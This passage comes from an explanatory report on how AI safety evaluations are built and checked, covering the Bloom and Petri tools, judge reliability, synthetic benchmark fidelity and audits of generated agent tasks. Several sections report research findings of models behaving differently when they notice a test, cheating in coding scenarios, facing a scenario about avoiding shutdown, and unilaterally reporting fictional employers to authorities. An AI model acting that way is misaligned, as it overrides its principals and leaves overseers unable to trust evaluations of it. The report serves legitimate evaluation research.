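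Two other features of the experiment favour a high correlation. Gupta and colleagues had refined the judge's instructions by studying the mistakes of Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, which they say is probably part of why these two models did best. They also picked trajectories from across the whole range of scores. Extreme cases are easier to rank, so the correlation might be lower in a set where most runs score 2 or 3.

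The researchers also had judge models score 50 trajectories five times each. Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed its score, while GPT-5 often did. A stable judge makes results easier to repeat, but it can be wrong in the same way every time.

### Checking the scenarios

The 40 hand-scored trajectories show whether the judge scores a run as a person would, but not how well the runs cover real use. If the scenarios were badly chosen, even a judge that matched people perfectly would give a misleading rate.

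Gupta and colleagues' other experiments suggest that the scenarios depend considerably on the model that writes them. They had four models write questions to test for political bias. Almost all of GPT-5's questions were neutral, while Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than the other three. Most of the questions from Claude and Grok were requests for opinions, while most from GPT-5 and Kimi K2 were about policy. A model under test could therefore look more or less biased depending on which model wrote the questions, even if the judge made no mistakes.

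The results also depend on which model plays the user. In the test of the model altered to become steadily more cheerful, the gap between the altered and normal versions was about 6 points with most of the models in that role, but about 1 point with GPT-5. The scenarios and the judge were the same each time.

The researchers compared Bloom with an earlier Anthropic test on one behaviour, whether Claude models favour themselves when they are supposed to judge neutrally. Both tests ranked four models in the same order. Bloom's seed contained examples in the style of the earlier test, though, so the agreement shows that Bloom can reproduce a design that people have already worked out. Changing Bloom's settings changed the order of some of the models. The researchers measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. It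 was 0.66 when they varied the number of examples, but only 0.38 when they varied how much the testing model reasoned. Sonnet 4.5 ranked as the least biased under almost every setting, so that result is more reliable than the order of the other three.

### Petri's broader search

Petri, a related tool that Anthropic released two months before Bloom, is for finding behaviours that nobody has named yet, whereas Bloom requires a named behaviour to start from. A researcher describes a situation in a few sentences, and an "auditor" model explores it with the model under test. The auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different approach. A judge model then scores each run on many qualities and picks out the most worrying ones for people to read. In Petri's first trial, Anthropic ran 111 such descriptions on 14 models. In some runs, models tried to report their fictional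 employer for wrongdoing. They sometimes did so even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as putting sugar in candy, which suggests that they were partly following a familiar story pattern. Petri's scores are a rough guide to where to look, and Bloom can then measure how common a behaviour is. Anthropic has since combined the two tools and handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit.

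### When a model notices the test

Both tools depend on the model treating an invented scene as it would a real one. When Gupta and colleagues checked their 2025 results for signs that models suspected a test, only Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4 regularly showed them. More models do so now. Chow reports that within a few months, Chinese models went from showing almost no awareness of being tested to showing nearly as much as American models (*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, 2026).

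Models can also recognise a test without mentioning it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 trajectories, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test trajectory as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones.

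These figures probably overstate what a model notices while it is working, since the researchers asked it directly. A different mix of real sessions could also change the ranking, because every model found real sessions more convincing when Claude Opus 4.5 had produced the AI's side. Instead of asking the models, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of six models with downloadable weights. The classifier could separate test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7 in each model.

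Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on this is mixed. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, a study at OpenAI, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests, contrary to the usual worry that models behave better when they think someone is watching. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose had a large effect, raising success when the stated purpose was right and lowering it when the purpose was wrong. The gap between tests and real use was also largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

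A small experiment on a newer model points the other way. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs in one test environment. The rate fell to 7% when a single line was added saying that the environment measured agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The result covers only one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. It may also fit with Hsu and Arnesen's finding, because the line revealed something about the test's purpose as well as the fact that it was a test.

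Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, during automated audits. In 43% of trajectories, a judge concluded that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema objects that the company gives little idea of how the choices changed. A developer can't correct a safety score for test awareness without knowing whether that awareness makes the model look better or worse. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model it was testing seemed to recognise the test.

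### Making the scenes more realistic

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) introduced two remedies. Staff rewrote the descriptions of situations by hand, adding concrete names and places and removing phrases that hinted at a lack of oversight. A model also checked each of the auditor's moves and sent back implausible ones. Together, these changes lowered the rate at which Claude models showed awareness of the test by a median of 47.3%, which would cut a 20% rate to about 10.5%. Rewriting alone lowered it by 21.7%, and the checking model alone by 37.2%.

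As a side effect of the changes, several models took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative. When staff read the trajectories, they found that some models had missed the temptations because these were now too well hidden among ordinary material. Without that reading, the drop might have passed for better behaviour.

In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the auditor real system prompts, tools and code. To measure the effect, they showed a model pairs of trajectories, one from a test and one real, and asked which was real. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the model picked the test, so 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart. In five coding scenarios where the only way to pass was to cheat, the rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. Sonnet 4.5's rate of cheating did not change significantly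 in the more realistic versions.

Real materials helped much less when the situation itself was suspicious. In a scenario where a model learns that it is about to be shut down and has a chance to prevent it, the win rate stayed near zero with the real materials alone. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and adding the materials to the rewritten version raised it to 19.3%. Some real conversations also look like tests. When Kissane and colleagues compared real trajectories with each other, Sonnet 4.5 tended to pick the ones with harmful requests as the tests. A developer who wants to test rare and dangerous situations may have to accept that those situations look like tests.

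In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had a separate copy of the model under test criticise several drafts of each of the auditor's moves and choose the one that looked most like real use. This made every model's test more convincing, but its effect on the models' behaviour varied.

| Model under test | Realism win rate before | Realism win rate after | Score for concerning behaviour |
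|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |

The change in scores can't be put down to the models' being less suspicious, and it doesn't show that the first three had been on their best behaviour until more realistic scenes exposed them, because the scenes had also changed in content. They became less blunt and more gradual. Sonnet 4.6 refused harmful requests that came out of nowhere, but went along with some that were buried in routine work. GPT-5.5's worst scores had come from drastic acts, such as emailing a regulator, when it found proof of wrongdoing and had nobody to turn to. The realistic scenes usually gave it somebody. The method also moved tests away from their original purpose, most of all for GPT-5.5, whose criticisms mentioned that purpose only about 9% of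 the time.

Ahlqvist and colleagues also ran models inside the software real users have, such as Claude Code. In coding scenarios, this raised Sonnet 4.6's win rate from 9% to 21% and GPT-5.5's from 0.1% to 3%. The gains for the other three models were too small to be statistically significant. Combining the two methods gave the highest rate for every model, but all the models still picked out the real session most of the time.

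The researchers hand-labelled only 65 trajectories, which they used to choose a judge for spotting remarks about being tested. A judge that scored one quality at a time matched their labels better than Petri's usual judge, which scores all qualities together. The researchers did not check the scores for realism or concerning behaviour against human judgement.

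## Generated tests compared with the originals they imitate

A more realistic scene makes a generated test more convincing, but doesn't show that the test gives the right result. Researchers can check whether it does by having a model imitate an existing test made by people and giving both versions to the same models. Most of these comparisons use question-answering tests, which are easier to copy than an agent's tools and records.

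### Two reading tests and their copies

In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo imitate two reading comprehension tests built on Wikipedia passages, DROP and CondaQA. DROP's questions require steps such as adding or comparing numbers from the passage. CondaQA tests whether a model understands negation. In one example, a fire destroys nearly everything a man owns except a guitar and a car, and the question is whether he could still use the guitar. CondaQA repeats each question with three edited passages. One rewords the negation, one changes what it covers (so that the guitar burns too), and one removes it. A model that relies on a shortcut will seldom answer all four versions correctly.

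The instructions for the original crowdworkers worked badly as prompts, so the researchers wrote new ones that guided the model step by step. For each passage, the model wrote eight questions and picked the first that passed a series of checks. After each round of changes, one researcher read 16 results. The final DROP prompt produced a valid question in all 16 cases, but in only 89% of a larger sample. In the larger sample for CondaQA, 73% of the questions were valid.

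Sixteen language-processing researchers then compared generated items with originals, shown in random order. They judged 65% of the generated CondaQA questions valid, compared with 58% of the originals. For DROP, the figures were 81% and 78%. The comparison used about 30 pairs of questions from each test, so these gaps amount to one or two questions, and the two versions were about equally good by this measure. The standard for validity was also uncertain, since the reviewers and the researcher who had checked the prompts agreed only 48% of the time on whether a generated CondaQA question was valid.

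Gill and colleagues compared difficulty using only the generated items that one of them considered valid and that at least two of three paid annotators answered the same way, so flawed items should explain little of the difference in scores. The CondaQA columns below give the percentage of questions that a model answered correctly for all four passages. The DROP columns give a score out of 100 for how closely the model's answers matched the correct ones.

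| Model | CondaQA, original | CondaQA, generated | DROP, original | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 41.9 | 52.3 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 37.2 | 47.7 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 39.5 | 45.5 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 39.5 | 38.6 | 57.9 | 75.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 51.2 | 36.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |

Every model scored higher on the DROP copy than on the original, by 21 points on average, but the ranking of the five models stayed the same. On the CondaQA copy, Llama fell from first place to last, and the correlation between the two rankings is about −0.36. Gill and colleagues conclude that generated tests can't yet reliably replace human-written ones, even if they are used only to compare models.

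The CondaQA evidence for this is weak, because the generated version had only 44 complete sets of four passages. The best and worst models on it were seven sets apart, and each score has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, so a different 44 sets might well have ranked the models differently. The gap on DROP probably overstates how much easier generated questions are, because the originals in the comparison were unusually hard. GPT-4o scored 61.7 on those originals but 83.1 on a larger sample of 1,000 original DROP questions, close to its 84.8 on the generated ones. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, since all five models also scored higher on the generated version of CondaQA when they had to answer for only the unedited passage.

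### Why the copies come out easier

The CondaQA questions written by people averaged 27 words, compared with 18 for the model's. People also interpreted the instructions more freely, and the reviewers sometimes counted this against them. Like the crowdworkers who approved Anthropic's model-written questions, these reviewers judged whether each item followed the rules, which gives little indication of how hard it is.

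Filtering may also remove the hard questions. Gill and colleagues say their step-by-step prompts and checks may have improved validity but made the questions easier. *InfoSynth*, by Garg, Zhao and colleagues (2026), provides some support for this. They had GPT-4o write programming problems with solutions and tests. When they discarded problems whose solutions failed the tests and clarified the wording of the rest, the set became less novel. They suggest that the more unusual problems were harder for the model to solve, so fewer of them passed the tests.

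Programming problems can be made harder without paying people to confirm the answers, because software can check a solution to a problem of any difficulty by running it. Garg and colleagues had a model write an easier, an equally hard and a harder variant of existing problems, and let it revise its solutions after seeing the test results. The resulting problems were harder than those from earlier generation methods. People checked 100 from each of six sets and found 96% to 98% fully correct. Questions about what a sentence implies have no such automatic check, so making them harder means paying people to confirm the answers. Gill and colleagues generated their questions almost for free, then spent $1,744 on answers to them.

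### Copies that keep the order

Questions grounded in documents have produced a more favourable result. Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, split each document into sections and had a model list the topics in each. For every topic, the model wrote a question, an answer and an explanation of why the answer was right. Only the model writing the questions can see the document, so it can write questions that it would struggle to answer if tested.

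One study had models write new questions about passages from 12 existing datasets that already had human-written questions, then tested 13 models on both sets. When five models shared the writing, the generated multiple-choice questions ranked the 13 models almost as the human questions did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.91. However, a model had reworded most of the human questions so that they made sense without the passage, and had added wrong options.

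The correlation also depends on the question format and on which models write the questions. For open-ended questions written by the same five models, it was only 0.61. When a single model wrote multiple-choice questions, it ranged from 0.25 for the small Llama-3.2-3B to 0.92 for Llama-4-Maverick. A team that uses one model and one format may therefore get a correlation well below the headline figure.

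In a separate experiment, Majurski and Matuszek had another model write questions from free textbooks in six subjects covered by MMLU-Pro, a widely used exam for language models. The correlation with the real exam was 0.83, even though the generated questions didn't follow its topics. The researchers read 120 of these questions and found that 111 had a completely correct question and answer. In one of the failures, the model named chromium oxide as the film that protects stainless steel from rust. This is chemically correct, but the textbook said only "an oxide layer", so the answer went beyond its source.

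In a different field, library cataloguing, *SHELF* (Bommarito, 2026) tested how well model rankings based on generated text carry over to human-written text. The test set contains 62,899 documents written by language models, each with a specified subject, genre and audience. Bommarito used them to rank 24 embedding models, which turn text into numbers so that software can sort or search it. The same models then sorted human-written material by subject, using university library catalogue records and passages from Project Gutenberg's free books.

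The ranking on generated documents had a correlation of 0.87 with the ranking on book passages and 0.77 with the ranking on catalogue records. The rankings on the two human-written collections had a higher correlation with each other, at 0.96. All these estimates are uncertain, and the interval around 0.77 runs from 0.43 to 0.96. Bommarito set a minimum correlation of 0.6 before running three further kinds of task, including search, and all three met it on both human-written collections.

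The scores themselves did not carry over from generated documents to book passages. A simple word-based classifier scored 0.88 out of 1 when Bommarito trained and tested it on generated documents, and 0.51 when it was trained and tested on book passages. When it was trained on generated documents and tested on book passages, it scored 0.32. This was partly because the generated documents often contained words that revealed their labels. The subject's name appeared in the first 200 words of 19% of the generated documents, compared with 6% of the book passages. Deleting these revealing words lowered the models' scores on the generated documents by about 3 points on average but barely changed the models' ranking.

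Bommarito tested fairly small embedding models on sorting texts, so the result may not extend to agents. Some of the models were also much weaker than others, which made the group easier to rank correctly. Without the three weakest entries, the lowest correlation with human-written material fell to 0.66.

### When easy questions spoil the ranking

An easier test can still rank agents correctly if it has enough tasks that the better agent passes and the worse one fails. The DROP copy, for example, was easier than the original but still ranked its five models correctly.

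Suppose two agents pass 70% and 60% of the real requests at the online shop. The shop generates 200 tasks that turn out to be easier, and the agents pass 90% and 80% of tasks like these. The gap is still 10 points. If chance affects each result independently, the worse agent has only about a 0.2% chance of getting the higher score. If the generated tasks are instead so easy that the agents pass 99% and 98%, they fail an average of two and four of the 200 tasks. The worse agent then scores higher about 15% of the time, and the two tie another 12%.

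Mistakes in the test also matter more when scores bunch near the top. If three of the 200 reference answers are wrong and the worse agent makes the same mistakes, it gains 1.5 points. That is small compared with the gap between the agents in the first set, but larger than the gap in the second.

Majurski and Matuszek found one such case, in which GPT-4.1-mini wrote multiple-choice questions so easy that all the models scored close to 100%. The correlation with the human ranking was 0.75, compared with 0.91 for the group of five writers. The questions came from 1,200 passages, and a smaller set would probably have correlated less well. The researchers suspect that this writer put so much detail into its questions that it helped the models find the answer. Length alone is a poor warning sign, since generated questions can be easy when they are long, as here, or short, as in CondaQA.

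Adding more tasks of the same kind reduces the effect of luck, but it is inefficient. In the example with 99% and 98%, most tasks don't help show which agent is better. A team would do better to replace many of the tasks that every agent passes with harder ones, while keeping some of the easy tasks as regression tests.

### Do strong models write good tests?

*BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared how well models write test questions with how well they answer them. Six models wrote new questions from summaries of existing tests in computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's beliefs. Ten models answered the questions. Automatic checks removed about 11% of the 16,669 questions, for example because they were ambiguous or had a wrong answer.

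The researchers rated each writer partly by discrimination, which measures whether the models that get a question right also tend to do well on the rest of the test. Discrimination is zero when every model gets the question right, or when models get it right or wrong at random. It is negative when weaker models get the question right more often than stronger ones, in which case the recorded answer may well be wrong.

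The six writers' answering ability and writing ability had a Spearman correlation of about 0.37. With so few writers, chance would produce a correlation at least that high about a quarter of the time. The result is not a good reason to choose a writer by its test scores, but it doesn't rule out a strong relationship.

Writers with more rejected questions also tended to write less discriminating ones, with a Pearson correlation (which uses values instead of ranks) of about −0.62. Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that many seemingly hard tests are hard because their questions are faulty. That is plausible, but the correlation depends heavily on GPT-5 mini, which had the fewest rejected questions and the highest discrimination.

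| Writer | Questions rejected | Average discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.5% | 0.301 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.0% | 0.205 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 7.8% | 0.213 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.9% | 0.241 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash | 12.6% | 0.209 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 14.1% | 0.189 |

Among the other five, the correlation is about −0.15. The checks also flagged different problems from the ones people noticed. Two reviewers gave complete ratings to 146 questions, and five of those questions had a fatal flaw according to at least one reviewer. None of the five came from Doubao, although the checks had rejected 12.6% of its questions.

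### Models that do well on their own tests

A model may have an advantage on questions it wrote, because they reflect its knowledge and phrasing. *Silencer* (2025) reports that models generally did better on their own tests, with an average self-bias of 0.103 on one task and 0.058 on another, where zero would mean no advantage. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) examines translation tests in which one model both wrote the texts and graded the translations. Each model ranked first on its own test, regardless of how it ranked on the other models' tests. The biases from writing and grading added together, and more varied source texts only partly reduced the problem.

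Zheng and colleagues found much less tendency for models to score higher on questions they had written. On their English computer-science questions, which had two extra writers, GPT models scored 2.6 percentage points higher on questions from their own family than on the rest. Claude scored 9.1 points lower on its own questions, and Qwen 3.1 points lower. Claude and Qwen also wrote the questions that were hardest for the models as a group, which explains part of their lower scores. In Gill and colleagues' comparison, GPT-4-Turbo wrote the generated versions but gained no more from them than GPT-4o did.

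The difference in grading may explain why the results conflict. In *BenchBench*, programs checked about 78% of the answers, and a model that hadn't written any of the questions judged the rest. In the translation tests, the model that wrote the tests could favour its own style both when writing them and when grading the answers. A team comparing agents built on several models can reduce this risk by using models outside the comparison to write the tests and judge the answers, or by having several models write the tests.

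### Measuring a copy of an agent test

A generated test can differ from its original in more ways when it evaluates an agent, because two tests can contain similar requests but require different tools. Wang and colleagues built SynAE to measure these differences. It compares two sets of recorded agent runs, which include the user's instructions, the reference tool calls and the final answers.

The validity rate is the share of records in which the tool calls or answer accomplish what the user asked. By default, a model judge decides this. On 100 records that people had also labelled, the judge agreed with them fairly well (Cohen's kappa of 0.61) but made a noticeable number of mistakes.

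Tool usage match compares how often each tool appears in the real and generated sets. Say 50% of tool calls in the shop's real runs look up an order, 30% issue a refund and 20% cancel an order, while the generated set has 50%, 10% and 40%. The measure is half the sum of the differences between these shares, or (0 + 20 + 20) / 2 = 20 percentage points, which SynAE records as 0.2. Despite the name, 0 is a perfect match and 1 means the two sets have no tools in common.

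K-step planning match applies the same idea to sequences. With k = 2, it compares what follows each tool in the real and generated data. After looking up an order, real runs might issue a refund 60% of the time and cancel the order 40% of the time, while generated runs do the reverse, which is a difference of 0.2. SynAE then combines the differences for all the tools, giving more weight to tools that occur often in the real data. With k = 3, the metric compares what follows each pair of calls.

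The other two measures require agents to attempt both sets. Task difficulty difference is the average absolute gap between an agent's success rates on the two sets. Ranking divergence is the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, so a high value is good. A reader can calculate both by hand for one of Wang and colleagues' experiments. The original was T1, a public set of 225 conversations in which an assistant recommends tourist attractions, and a small Nemotron model generated the copy.

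| Agent | Success on original | Success on copy | Gap | Rank, original | Rank, copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 63.6% | 32.0% | 31.6 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 96.0% | 29.7% | 66.3 | 2 | 3 |

The task difficulty difference is (0 + 31.6 + 66.3) / 3, or about 33 points. Two agents each moved one place, so the squared differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 6 × 2 / (3 × 8) = 0.5. This copy was much harder than its original, so generated tests aren't always easier than the tests they imitate. The change in order depends on a gap of only 2.3 points between Agents 2 and 3. If Agent 3 had scored slightly higher, the correlation would have been a perfect 1, even though that agent's success rate would still have fallen by more than 60 points.

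### Damaging a test on purpose

Wang and colleagues also damaged the data in controlled ways to see which measures would change. In blank filling, they hid some of the words in the user's instructions and had a model fill the gaps. When they hid 10% of the words in T1, 64% of the final answers in the copy closely resembled a real one. When they hid 90%, only 24% did, and the difference in difficulty grew from 5 to 16 points. The three agents still ranked in the original order.

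When every word was hidden, the model had to invent the conversations, and only 4% of the answers resembled real ones. But the copy's difficulty differed from the original's by only 3 points, the smallest difference in the experiment apart from the undamaged data, so a copy can evidently match the original's difficulty by accident. As the share of hidden words rose to 90%, the wording became more varied, but the conversations covered a narrower mix of cities and attraction types.

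In the duplication experiment on ACP, a set of 260 yes-or-no questions about planning, Wang and colleagues filled the entire set with copies of one question. Success rates were off by 46 points on average, but the correlation between the rankings stayed at 1.

This result reflects the three agents more than the duplicated test. They ran on models with roughly 1, 4 and 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), so they were tiny by current standards and differed a lot in ability. With three agents and no ties, the rank correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. Ranking them at random would give a perfect correlation one time in six and at least 0.5 half the time. A developer choosing between several strong agents with similar scores needs a much more precise test.

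The reference answers are another reason for doubt. In the blank-filling and duplication experiments, the 8-billion-parameter model that wrote the new tool calls and answers was also one of the three agents. On ACP, the judge accepted only 63% of the answers even when the questions were unchanged, so either the answers or the judge must often have been wrong.

### Repairing a lopsided test set

The measures are more useful for finding what is wrong with a test set, as Wang and colleagues show with a hypothetical data owner. They removed 90% of T1's conversations about four kinds of attraction, including sport and food. The owner must fill the gap without making the rest of the test set worse. SynAE's summary scores run from 0 to 1. Fidelity measures resemblance to the original data. Diversity was 0.72 before the removal.

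| Test set | Validity | Fidelity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lopsided data | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Relabelled | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Generated with Llama 3.1 8B | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Generated with Nemotron Nano 9B | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| Generated with GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.70 |

The owner first tries a simple fix, swapping keywords so that a request for art attractions becomes a request for sporting ones. This restores much of the variety, but validity drops to 0.82. In some conversations, the user asks about sport and the assistant offers museums or concerts. Generating whole new conversations avoids such contradictions. The two smaller models produce valid conversations that resemble the originals less, while GPT-4o-mini nearly restores the variety and keeps most of the resemblance.

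The diversity score alone would have made the relabelled set look like a success, and a validity check alone would have shown little difference between the three generated sets. A shop whose tasks are nearly all cancellations could use the same measures, but it would have to know which requests were missing. The researchers knew what the full set should contain because they had removed the conversations themselves. Fidelity also appears to be measured against the lopsided data, so any repair must lower the fidelity score a little.

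All of the "real" data in these experiments came from public tests, which are tidier than a company's logs. The comparison also uses fixed records, in which the user's next message doesn't depend on what the agent has just done. In live tests, the simulated user can change the outcome. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found this by comparing language models with 451 people in the user's role.

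*AlphaEval* (2026) offers a more demanding set of tasks to copy. Its 94 tasks come from seven companies that use agents in their main business, and the best agent scored only 64.41 out of 100. If a generated copy ranked a dozen strong agents in the same order as the original, that would be much better evidence than a perfect correlation among three small agents.

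## What reviewers find when they check generated agent tasks

Most generated agent tests have no human-written original to compare them with, so the people who build them look for faults by reading the tasks. In *ATBench*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) read every item in their test and counted their changes. The model under test has to decide whether the agent in each of 1,000 trajectories behaved safely. The test therefore measures model judges and guard models (models that screen an agent's behaviour for danger), not the agents themselves. A judge that classifies a mislabelled trajectory correctly loses a point.

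Each unsafe trajectory also has three more specific labels. The risk source is where the danger came from, such as a malicious user or a tampered tool result. The failure mode is what the agent did wrong, and the harm is the kind of damage that follows.

These labels are set before the trajectory is generated. The software picks a risk source, a failure mode, a harm and some tools. A planning model then writes an outline with the user's task, the steps, the point where the danger appears and whether the agent will handle it safely. Further model calls fill in the request, the tool calls, the tool results and the agent's replies, one step at a time. The same outline can produce a safe and an unsafe version. In some longer trajectories, the danger depends on something that happened much earlier. For example, an agent sets up a support group for one request and later removes a colleague from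 it without asking for confirmation, which also starts taking 14 active tickets away from that person.

Each trajectory then goes through two filters. First, a program checks that every tool exists and that every call has the right format and parameters. Then a model checks that the trajectory is plausible and that the labels fit what happens in it.

Five of the authors, all graduate students who work on agent safety, reviewed the 1,000 trajectories that had passed both filters. Two of them read each trajectory independently, and a third settled disagreements. They changed only five safe-or-unsafe verdicts, four from unsafe to safe and one from safe to unsafe. But they corrected 165 finer labels in 129 trajectories, so 26% of the 497 unsafe trajectories had contained at least one wrong label.

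In a separate study, three graduate students independently labelled 50 of the unsafe trajectories. The last column shows how often their labels matched the corrected ones.

| Label | Options | Changed in the audit | Match with independent labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk source | 8 | 64 of 497 (12.9%) | 84.7% |
| Failure mode | 14 | 67 of 497 (13.5%) | 67.3% |
| Harm | 10 | 34 of 497 (6.8%) | 84.7% |

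### Why the verdict survives and the details don't

In one unsafe trajectory, a user asks the agent to pay $150 to a supplier called Acme Vendor Solutions. The record the agent looks up lists another company as the account holder, but the agent pays anyway. The trajectory is labeled as a failure to validate a tool's output. A reader could also judge it unsafe under another of the 14 options, because the agent spent money without asking for confirmation.

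The planning model sets the verdict first, and everything else is based on it. If the model playing the agent makes a slightly different mistake from the planned one, the failure mode label will be wrong even though the verdict is still right. The filtering model can catch a label that contradicts the trajectory, but it may well accept one when another would fit better.

The students' results suggest that even people find some failure modes hard to tell apart. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this difficulty explains part of the models' low scores. It can't explain most of the gap, because the best model named the recorded failure mode only 16.5% of the time.

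Generated verdicts are less robust when they depend on details. For example, when a grader compares databases, one wrong value in the reference answer can cause it to mark a correct run as a failure.

### Three other audits

*τ-Emotion-Bench* (Singh, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) had this problem. It extends *τ-bench* to 580 customer-service tasks in ten fields, with simulated customers in different moods. *VoiceAgentBench* (Jain, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) tests voice assistants on 6,134 spoken requests in English and six Indian languages. *WorldBench* (Ranaldi, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on office work in eight countries or regions. In one task, the agent works for a stock controller at a pharmacy in Cardiff and has to record a short delivery of amoxicillin.

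The three audits looked for different things, so their results can't be read as error rates on a common scale.

| Test | Reviewers | What they saw | What counted as an error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *τ-Emotion-Bench* | The researchers | Every task that passed the automatic checks, with its reference answer | A wrong, missing or unnecessary action in the reference answer | 101 tasks corrected |
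| *VoiceAgentBench* | Two annotators | A random sample of 507 requests, with their reference tool calls | A tool call, value or interpretation that didn't fit the request | 11 faulty items |
| *WorldBench* | 40 local people for each setting | Every candidate task, with its user, files and expected outcome | An unrealistic, culturally wrong or unsolvable task | 1,600 kept from 1,840 to 2,080 candidates |

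The 101 corrections in *τ-Emotion-Bench* came after fairly strict automatic checks. Software had replayed each reference answer to confirm that it ran, and an agent had attempted the tasks. These stages cut 2,266 candidates to 884. But a replay shows only that the actions are possible, and a refund to the wrong card can run without an error. The reviewers also found 23 tasks that relied on internal codes a customer wouldn't know, such as a payment ID, and replaced the codes with details such as the last four digits of a card. They rewrote another 23 tasks to make them harder rather than to fix errors.

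Singh and colleagues give two accounts of the review that led to the 101 corrections. In one place they say it covered the final 580 tasks, which would be a correction rate of 17%, and in another they say it covered the 884 tasks, which would be 11%. Either rate is high enough to distort the scores. If 101 of the final 580 reference answers had been wrong, a perfect agent might have scored only 83%. The researchers also had a person attempt some of the tasks that every model had failed in every trial. The person completed them, so at least those tasks were solvable.

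The error rate in *VoiceAgentBench* is much lower, at 2.2%. Its tasks are mostly simpler, and many of its English requests come from existing tests. Jain and colleagues call the 11 faults minor. In some of them, the reference answer gave the city, Chennai, instead of the neighbourhood in the request, Velachery. That difference would matter when booking a cab, and a strict grader could fail an assistant that gave the right neighbourhood.

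*WorldBench* dropped between 240 and 480 candidates, or 13% to 23%, but this isn't an error rate either. The researchers trimmed every setting to exactly 200 tasks, so they may have dropped some good ones. They also repaired faulty tasks where they could and counted those as kept. People had written 640 of the candidates, so the pool was only partly synthetic.

The reviewers were born in the relevant country and lived there, so they could judge whether a task fitted local laws and habits, which the other audits didn't focus on. Local knowledge can also affect grading. For example, one French task requires the amount "42,56", and an agent that writes "42.56" fails.

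### What a sample can establish

Annotators found 11 faults in a random sample of 507 requests from *VoiceAgentBench*, which suggests an error rate of about 1.2% to 3.8% for the whole benchmark (95% confidence interval). Across all 6,134 requests, that is roughly 75 to 235 faulty items, and all but the 11 identified are still in the test.

A small sample with no faults is only weak evidence that faults are rare. If 6% of a team's tasks were faulty, a sample of 50 would still have no faults about 4.5% of the time (0.94⁵⁰). A team that reads 50 tasks and finds nothing wrong can therefore be fairly confident that the fault rate is below 6%, but not that it is below 3%. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the fault rate after a clean sample is 3 divided by the number of tasks, so a team needs about 300 clean tasks to bring the limit down to 1%.

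The upper limit on the share of faulty tasks is higher for any one type of task. *VoiceAgentBench* has 320 requests that need several tool calls in the right order, such as finding the user's location before booking a cab. A random sample of 507 would contain about 26 of these. Even if all 26 were correct, up to 11% of the 320 could be faulty. Jain and colleagues had checked this type by hand when they generated it.

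The full audit of *ATBench* lets us calculate what reviewing only a sample would have missed. A random sample of 50 trajectories would have had a 77% chance of containing none of the five wrong verdicts. A random sample of 50 unsafe trajectories would have included about 13 with a wrong finer label, enough to reveal the problem, but the other 116 trajectories with wrong labels would have remained uncorrected.

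The trajectories in *ATBench* average almost 4,000 tokens, or roughly 3,000 words. If each reading takes 12 minutes, reading all 1,000 twice would take 400 hours. Reading a sample is a reasonable first step for a large test, and it may be enough if the error rate is far smaller than the differences between the agents. If the error rate is higher than that, or if the team wants to report why agents fail, someone has to read the rest. A set like the refund team's 41 cases is small enough to read in full.

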